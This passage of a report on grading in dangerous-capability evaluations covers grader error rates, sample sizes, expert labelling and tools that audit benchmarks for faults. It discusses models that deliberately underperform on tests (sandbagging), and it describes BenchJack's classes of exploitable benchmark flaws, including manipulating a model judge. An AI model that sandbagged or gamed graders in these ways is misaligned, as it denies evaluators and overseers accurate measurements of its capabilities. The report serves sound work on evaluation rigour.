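Easy tests become less useful as models improve. Suppose 90% of models without the capability now pass the lenient test, up from 40%. A pass then leaves the probability that a model has the capability at 32%, almost where it started, and a fail leaves it at 7.9%, no longer below the 4.8% threshold.

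Anthropic (2026) explained that its models pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly, so it can't make a strong case that the risk is low. Those passes aren't strong evidence that the risk is high, either. Anthropic also supported a large laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available before they end. It applied the stronger safeguards as a precaution, but because it was uncertain about the risk, it had a weak argument for asking other companies to do the same.

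OpenAI's Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because the answers might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built a new version of the test with 20 newer flaws.

Repeated false alarms can make people stop responding. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) warns that very conservative evaluations risk "crying wolf". In the example above, almost half of the lenient grader's alarms are false. If developers ignored about a quarter of its alarms but acted on all of the strict grader's, the two tests would have the same expected loss. The case for lenient grading therefore depends on developers still taking its alarms seriously.

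Lenient grading can even cause an evaluation to miss a dangerous capability when it compares two scores. Vaccaro and colleagues measure harmful uplift by dividing people's performance with AI by their performance without it, and give a fivefold increase as an example of a worrying effect. Suppose people succeed on 10% of attempts without AI and 50% with it. If a grader passes 40% of failed attempts and fails 2% of successful ones, the measured success rates are 46% and 69%, an increase of only 1.5 times. If a stricter grader passes 2% of failed attempts and fails 30% of successful ones, the measured rates are 9% and 36%, an increase of about four times. The lenient grader hides most of the uplift because it inflates the score without AI more than the score with it. Uplift studies therefore need graders that rarely pass failed attempts, even though missing a dangerous capability is worse than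 a false alarm.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that if each new model is compared with those already available, and that baseline keeps moving, the total risk can rise without any single comparison revealing it.

### What a zero on a strict test proves

Strict scores can stay at zero until a model completes the whole task, as happened on AISI's hardest cyber range. A zero can still be useful evidence, but only if the model has made enough attempts.

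Kaur does the calculation for tests in which evaluators try to get harmful replies from a model. If none of 520 independent attempts produces one, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.57%. But a model with a true rate of 0.1% would produce no harmful replies in 520 attempts 59% of the time, and a user who made 1,000 attempts would have a 63% chance of getting one or more.

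The number of attempts needed rises quickly when the evaluator wants strong evidence about a rare event. Kaur considers a regulator who starts from even odds and thinks an unsafe release is 100 times as bad as a delay. The regulator would need 915 attempts without a harmful reply to conclude that the rate is 0.5% rather than 1%, and about 92,000 to conclude that it is 0.005% rather than 0.01%. In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi found that several widely cited negative results came from too few trials to support the policy claims based on them. Their method of checking results as they arrive needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent.

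Grading an easier step reduces the number of runs needed. If an agent completes an attack in 1% of runs, an evaluator needs 299 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it happen. If the agent reaches a critical earlier step in 10% of runs, 29 are enough to have the same chance of seeing that step. Reaching that step doesn't prove that the agent can finish the attack, but it can justify more testing or temporary safeguards.

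### Models that underperform on purpose

Neither grader can detect a capability that a model deliberately hides, a behavior researchers call sandbagging. AISI found that models could sometimes sandbag when prompted to. If half of the capable models in the worked example failed on purpose, the probability that a model has the capability after a fail would be 27% with the lenient grader and 22% with the strict one, so neither result would be reassuring. Even if only about 5% did, a fail with the lenient grader would leave the probability at the 4.8% threshold.

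An evaluator can estimate how often a test detects a dangerous capability by running the test on a model known to have it. But Kaur points out that this estimate will be too high if the new model recognises the test and holds back.

Weak testing can have the same effect even if the model doesn't intend it. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) warns that evaluators may fail to bring out abilities that a malicious user could find. Better prompts, better tools and more attempts can help, but a more generous grader can't give credit for work the model never produced.

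### When a pass is reassuring

When a pass means that a safeguard works, lenient grading is more dangerous than strict grading. Suppose a developer is 70% sure that a safeguard works, and tests it with graders that have the same error rates as before. The chance that the safeguard doesn't work is still 15% after a pass from the lenient grader, but only 1.2% after a pass from the strict one. If relying on a broken safeguard is 20 times as bad as rejecting a good one, only a pass from the strict grader justifies relying on the safeguard.

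*AILuminate* (2025), a safety benchmark from the industry group MLCommons, follows this reasoning. Its designers built the grader to minimise the "false-safe rate", or how often it classifies harmful replies as acceptable.

Small changes in what counts as a refusal can greatly change the measured refusal rate. In the Nova Premier evaluation, the model refused 17% of the biology prompts outright and partly deflected another 18%, so counting partial deflections as refusals would raise the rate to 35%. OpenAI reported that when it tested attempts to get around Astra's hacking restrictions, the model refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the grader had mistaken half of the harmful replies for refusals, Astra's true refusal rate would have been 83%.

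Errors of this kind matter more as models become more capable. In early 2025, Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* reported that the argument for a model's safety would have to shift from what the model can't do to what its safeguards prevent. OpenAI made that shift with Astra when it concluded that the model had Critical hacking ability and based its case for release on the safeguards.

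The same reasoning applies to claims that a model is useful for safety research. Suppose an agent writes plausible code for an experiment but never gets a result. Partial credit is reasonable if the test is meant to show whether AI may soon automate AI research, which Karnofsky lists as a possible danger. But a laboratory deciding whether to rely on the agent's safety research should give no credit for the missing result, because it might otherwise trust a protection that nobody has shown to work.

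## A grading standard for dangerous-capability evaluations

To choose between a lenient and a strict grader, evaluators need to know how often each one is wrong. Official rules and guidance on AI testing have begun to address this, but they leave most of the details to evaluators.

### What official rules say about graders

*Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), the safety chapter of the EU's code for general-purpose AI, sets "high scientific and technical rigour" as the quality standard for model evaluations. This includes internal validity, meaning that results are "as accurate as scientifically possible in the evaluation setting". A company can demonstrate this with large samples, detailed inspection of runs, or rates of agreement among its human annotators. These examples don't include a grader's false-pass or false-fail rate. A grader that passed 40% of failed runs could hardly satisfy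 the definition, but a company could follow several of the examples without discovering the problem.

Grading errors can also affect how much testing a model receives. Companies that sign the code must have independent outside evaluators test their models, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). They are exempt if a model is comparably safe to an earlier one or if they can't find evaluators after reasonable efforts. One condition for being comparably safe is that the new model scores no higher than the old one on relevant benchmarks, within a negligible margin. Suppose the old model truly succeeds on 20% of runs and the new one on 30%. A grader with a false-pass rate of 35% and a false-fail rate of 15% would report 45% and 50%, halving the difference from 10 percentage points to 5. The code requires "a sufficiently wide safety margin" for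 measurement errors, but a company can't choose that margin sensibly without knowing its grader's error rates.

The code also requires good elicitation, which means getting the model to show what it can do. The Future of Life Institute's *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises the rule as requiring state-of-the-art methods that match the abilities of likely attackers. A grader that marks successful runs as failures would waste much of that effort.

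In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released draft guidance, AI 800-2, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, and took comments until the end of March. The draft describes its practices for choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting results as preliminary and voluntary. In *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), researchers at Princeton quote its advice to "consider reporting both aggregate statistics and item-level results" and support its suggestion that evaluators release transcripts. They also want a stronger warning about faulty graders, because a wrong answer key can make an agent that is confident and right look overconfident. When they removed τ-bench tasks with known grading errors, almost every agent scored better at predicting its own success.

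The clearest advice on graders comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI institutes in ten jurisdictions, including the EU, the UK and the US. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) says that automated scoring should be "validated against human judgements on a representative sample" and that evaluators should check the grader for bias. It doesn't set a sample size or a maximum error rate. Agent evaluations are formally outside its scope, though it says that many of its practices apply to them.

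Under the safety frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, a grading error can change which safeguards a model gets. The companies can also revise these frameworks. The Future of Life Institute's *Risk Governance* (2025) lists version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025, and Anthropic has since moved to version 3.0. A fixed, published grading procedure would let outsiders compare test results from before and after a revision.

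### Fix the criterion and test the grader

Before running the model, the evaluator should write down what counts as success, which shortcuts are forbidden and what score would lead to action. Otherwise, people can choose the definition that suits them after seeing the result. In tests at NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), Hamin and Edelman found that at least 4.8% of CVE-Bench logs recorded a success because the agent crashed the server with a generic attack, without using the security flaw the task was about. Making the site unresponsive is one of CVE-Bench's eight goals, so an evaluator needs to decide in advance whether such a crash counts.

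The International Network recommends preregistration, in which evaluators document, review and approve the planned experiments and a draft report before they start work on the model. This takes experts' time and makes later changes harder. Rubrics often need changes once people see real outputs, so evaluators should revise them on practice tasks and keep other tasks for the final score. The network suggests using 70–80% of the tasks for tuning as a starting point, which in a small test of 100 tasks would leave only 20 to 30 for the final score. It also says that the number of tasks matters more than the percentage.

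The evaluator should then check that an agent that does nothing fails every task and that a reference solution known to work passes. In their checklist, Zhu and colleagues already ask for results from trivial agents, and running one takes almost no effort. Reference solutions can take hours each to produce, as they did for CVE-Bench, and for a biological or cyber test the solution may be dangerous to publish. Neither check shows how the grader handles almost correct solutions, so the evaluator should grade some of those too.

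### Label both passes and failures

After the test, human experts should grade random samples of the runs the grader passed and the runs it failed. At least two experts should grade each sampled run without seeing the grader's verdict. The samples should cover as many different tasks as possible.

Suppose the experts check 60 passes and find no mistakes. If a share a of all the passes were wrong, the chance of finding none would be

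(1 − a)⁶⁰

This chance is 5% when a is 4.9%, so the evaluator can be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of the passes are wrong. The table gives this upper limit for other sample sizes.

| Runs checked | Upper limit if none is wrong | Upper limit if one is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 14.9% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 7.7% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |

The evaluator has to choose the sample size beforehand. The 95% figure would be wrong if the evaluator checked more runs only when the first batch contained a mistake, and stopped once the limit looked acceptable.

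The share of passes that are wrong is not the false-pass rate, which is a share of the failed runs. If r is the reported success rate and b is the share of failures that are wrong, then

f_pass = r·a / (r·a + (1 − r)(1 − b))

The next table applies this to 1,000 runs, assuming that 4.9% of the passes are wrong and that the grader's failures are all correct.

| Runs the grader passed | Wrong passes | Runs that should have failed | False-pass rate |
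|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 905 | 0.5% |
| 300 | 15 | 715 | 2% |
| 900 | 44 | 144 | 30% |

The same check of 60 passes therefore allows a false-pass rate of 0.5% in one test and 30% in another. An evaluator who confused the two figures could greatly underestimate how lenient the grader is towards a strong agent.

In a dangerous-capability evaluation, checking failures is usually most of the work. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 attempts to take over simulated networks, and the grader passes 20 and fails 980. Experts can check all 20 passes. If they also check 60 failures and find no hidden success, up to 4.9% of the 980 failures, or about 48 runs, could still be successes. The true success rate could then be 6.8% instead of the reported 2%. Checking 300 failures without finding a hidden success would reduce the possible number of hidden successes to about 10.

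A reliable first screen can save most of that labour. If system logs prove that the agent never got beyond the first machine in 800 of the failed runs, experts need to sample only from the other 180. If they check 60 of those and find no successes, at most about 9 hidden successes would remain. The screen must be certain, however, because an agent might take over the network by a route the designers didn't expect.

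The International Network advises evaluators to read transcripts, particularly those of failed runs and odd outputs. This focus helps find hidden successes but not false passes. Small random samples can also miss rare cheating: if one pass in 500 came from cheating, a sample of 60 would miss it 89% of the time. CAISI therefore recommends using AI tools to search every transcript, and asks evaluators to describe their review methods when they report results. CAISI gives its own reviewer model a list of known kinds of cheating, with examples, and has it separately flag runs in which cheating produced the pass. Evaluators should keep these search results apart from the random sample, because including runs chosen for looking suspicious would make the grader's error rate seem too high.

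### Publish the errors and both scores

Suppose the experts reject 2 of the 20 passes and find no success among 300 failures. The evaluator should publish those counts so readers can work out that the true success rate is probably between 1.8% and 2.8%. Publishing them takes almost no extra work once the labelling is finished, though a poor result may embarrass the evaluator.

The evaluator should also publish both error rates for each model tested. The false-pass rate here is about 0.2%, since the grader wrongly passed 2 of roughly 980 failed runs. The false-fail rate is much less certain. If the grader missed 10 successes and recognised 18, the rate would be about 36%, even though the experts found no false fails in 300 checks. When successes are this rare, checking even a large sample of runs graded as failures reveals little about the false-fail rate, which matters most for safety. It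 is better to test the grader on runs known to have succeeded, such as attacks that human experts carried out in different ways. If it recognised 60 out of 60, its false-fail rate on similar attacks would be below about 5%. This can be expensive because experts have to perform the attacks.

Evaluators should report all-pass and partial-credit scores side by side, so that readers can see progress even when the all-pass score is zero, though partial credit requires experts to agree on meaningful intermediate steps. Publishing the results for each task would also let readers apply a different scoring rule.

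### Freeze the grader

The evaluator should keep the same grader from the first run to the published score. The International Network recommends numbering versions to distinguish a redesign from an addition or a bug fix, and keeping logs from both the agent and the model judge. These logs are cheap to store, but a judge hosted by another company is harder to preserve because the host may change how the model runs or withdraw it. The evaluator can test each replacement judge on a fixed set of human-labelled runs.

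An evaluator who finds a fault in a frozen grader can correct it in a new version and publish the old and new scores, the reason for the change, and how many verdicts changed in each direction. The evaluator should regrade every saved run with the new version, since regrading the alarming passes alone could only make the model look safer.

### Automated audits of benchmarks

In 2026, three research teams published AI tools that look for faults in benchmarks. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents BenchJack, which looks for ways to get a high score without doing the tasks. Its coding agent studies how a benchmark grades runs, searches for eight classes of flaw, and builds a working demonstration.

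| Class of flaw | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Poor isolation | The agent and the grader share an environment |
| Accessible answers | The agent can reach the reference solution |
| Unsafe execution | The grader runs code or data that the agent controls |
| Judge manipulation | Text in the agent's output can influence a model judge |
| Weak text matching | The right words are enough to pass |
| Gaps in the logic | The check tests something easier than the task |
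| Misplaced trust | The grader relies on results the agent can alter |
| Excessive permissions | The agent has access it doesn't need |

BenchJack found 219 flaws in ten popular benchmarks and got nearly perfect scores on nine of them without solving a task. Those scores show that the exploits work, but the count of 219 is harder to interpret because some flaws can't be exploited on their own and many affect only one task. Poor isolation was less common than some other flaws, but a single case often exposed a whole benchmark. Poor isolation or misplaced trust enabled the main exploit on six of the ten benchmarks.

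Repairs worked well only on some designs. One round of fixes stopped almost all the original exploits, but rerunning BenchJack revealed new ones. The share of exploitable tasks fell by more than half on only four benchmarks: AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro. Further rounds on those four brought the share from nearly all tasks to under 10%, and to zero on WebArena and OSWorld. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench remained highly exploitable after one round. Wang, Li and colleagues conclude that patches can't fix a design in which the agent and the grader run in the same process.

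Zero here means that BenchJack could no longer find an exploit, but another attacker might still find one. A grader that rejected everything would also reach zero, so evaluators should rerun the reference solutions after every repair.

*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) describes Auto Benchmark Audit, a tool that checks individual tasks for faulty instructions, environments and grading. The tool found major issues in 25.7% of 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. For safety and alignment benchmarks, a broader category than dangerous-capability evaluations, the rate was 42.2%, and about half of those issues concerned grading.

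Some of these are false alarms. Human reviewers fully upheld 73% of a sample of 56 major findings, or 91% counting those that were partly correct. If the 73% rate held for all major findings, roughly 19% of the tasks would have a real major issue, not counting any the tool missed. When the tool could also read records of agents' runs, reviewers upheld 92% of 25 findings on SWE-bench Verified.

Removing the flagged tasks raised average scores on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2 by nearly 10%. The tool assigns its highest severity level only to issues that make a task unsolvable, so removing those tasks would raise scores even if the benchmarks' graders weren't too strict overall.

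BenchGuard compares each task's instructions, reference solution, grading script and environment. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used it to find 12 defects in ScienceAgentBench that the benchmark's designers later confirmed. One task's instructions required chemical structures in a standard notation, but its grading script checked for drug names. Experts had missed this defect in several rounds of review.

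Researchers have compared both tools with lists of issues that people had found independently.

| Tool | Benchmark | Known issues | Found exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto Benchmark Audit | Terminal-Bench 2 | 21 | 14 |
| Auto Benchmark Audit | BixBench | 24 | 15 |
| BenchGuard, best single model | BixBench | 24 | 13 |
| BenchGuard, five models together | BixBench | 24 | 20 |

Using five models found more issues but also produced 383 findings on 50 tasks, many of them duplicates. Tu and colleagues reviewed the 272 that didn't match the experts' list. Only 24 were strong candidates for real faults, and these involved five separate problems. The rest included minor clarifications and debatable scientific choices. The review took less than an hour, and the audit cost less than $15. In one of the better findings, all five models noticed that a reference solution silently dropped two samples,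 which the experts had not listed.

At these prices, evaluators should run such tools before every important test and have people check the findings. The tools can't replace labelled samples, because finding a possible exploit doesn't show how often real agents used it.

### Cost, training and secrecy

Expert labelling is expensive, but RAND warns that model judges often disagree with experts in specialised and safety-critical fields. In the network example, if two experts each spent 40 minutes on every one of the 20 passes and 300 failures, they would need about 427 hours in total, or roughly $43,000 at $100 an hour. With the reliable first screen, they would check 80 runs for about $11,000. That is a substantial sum for a small evaluator but not for a company deciding whether to release a leading model. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) recommends a tiered approach that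 reserves the more rigorous and costly evaluations for some models.

Evaluators can also use prediction-powered inference, in which a model judge grades every run and experts grade a random sample. The estimate is the judge's pass rate on all runs, plus the experts' pass rate on the sample, minus the judge's pass rate on the sample. If the judge passes 10% of all runs, and in a sample of 100 the judge passes 12 and the experts pass 9, the estimate is 10% + 9% − 12% = 7%. The method saves the most labelling when the judge and the experts usually agree.

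Another objection is that developers could train models against a published grader, deliberately or by accident. But publishing graders helps people find faults in them, and outsiders found many of the faults in τ-bench and KernelBench by reading or running the graders. For dangerous capabilities, a reasonable compromise is to publish the success criterion, the version number and the error counts, while keeping the tasks and grading code private. Evaluators could then use fresh labels for each model to check whether training had made false passes more common. After replacing harmless tasks, they could publish the old ones with their graders.

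Outsiders can't check a secret test themselves, so someone independent has to run or audit it. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a 2026 programme in which NIST tests models on data their developers haven't seen, starting with models that process images and text. The EU code defines independent evaluators as having "no financial, operational, or management dependence" on the developer. It also lets a company show that its results are reproducible by securely sharing its evaluation data, code and methods with the EU's AI Office.

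The public sees much less. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* notes that companies only have to publish summarised reports, with "high-level descriptions" of the results. An auditor could add how many passes and how many failures it checked, and how many of each it found to be wrong. These four numbers wouldn't reveal any answers. Readers would still have to trust the auditor's labels, but a second auditor could regrade part of the sample and publish how often the two agreed.
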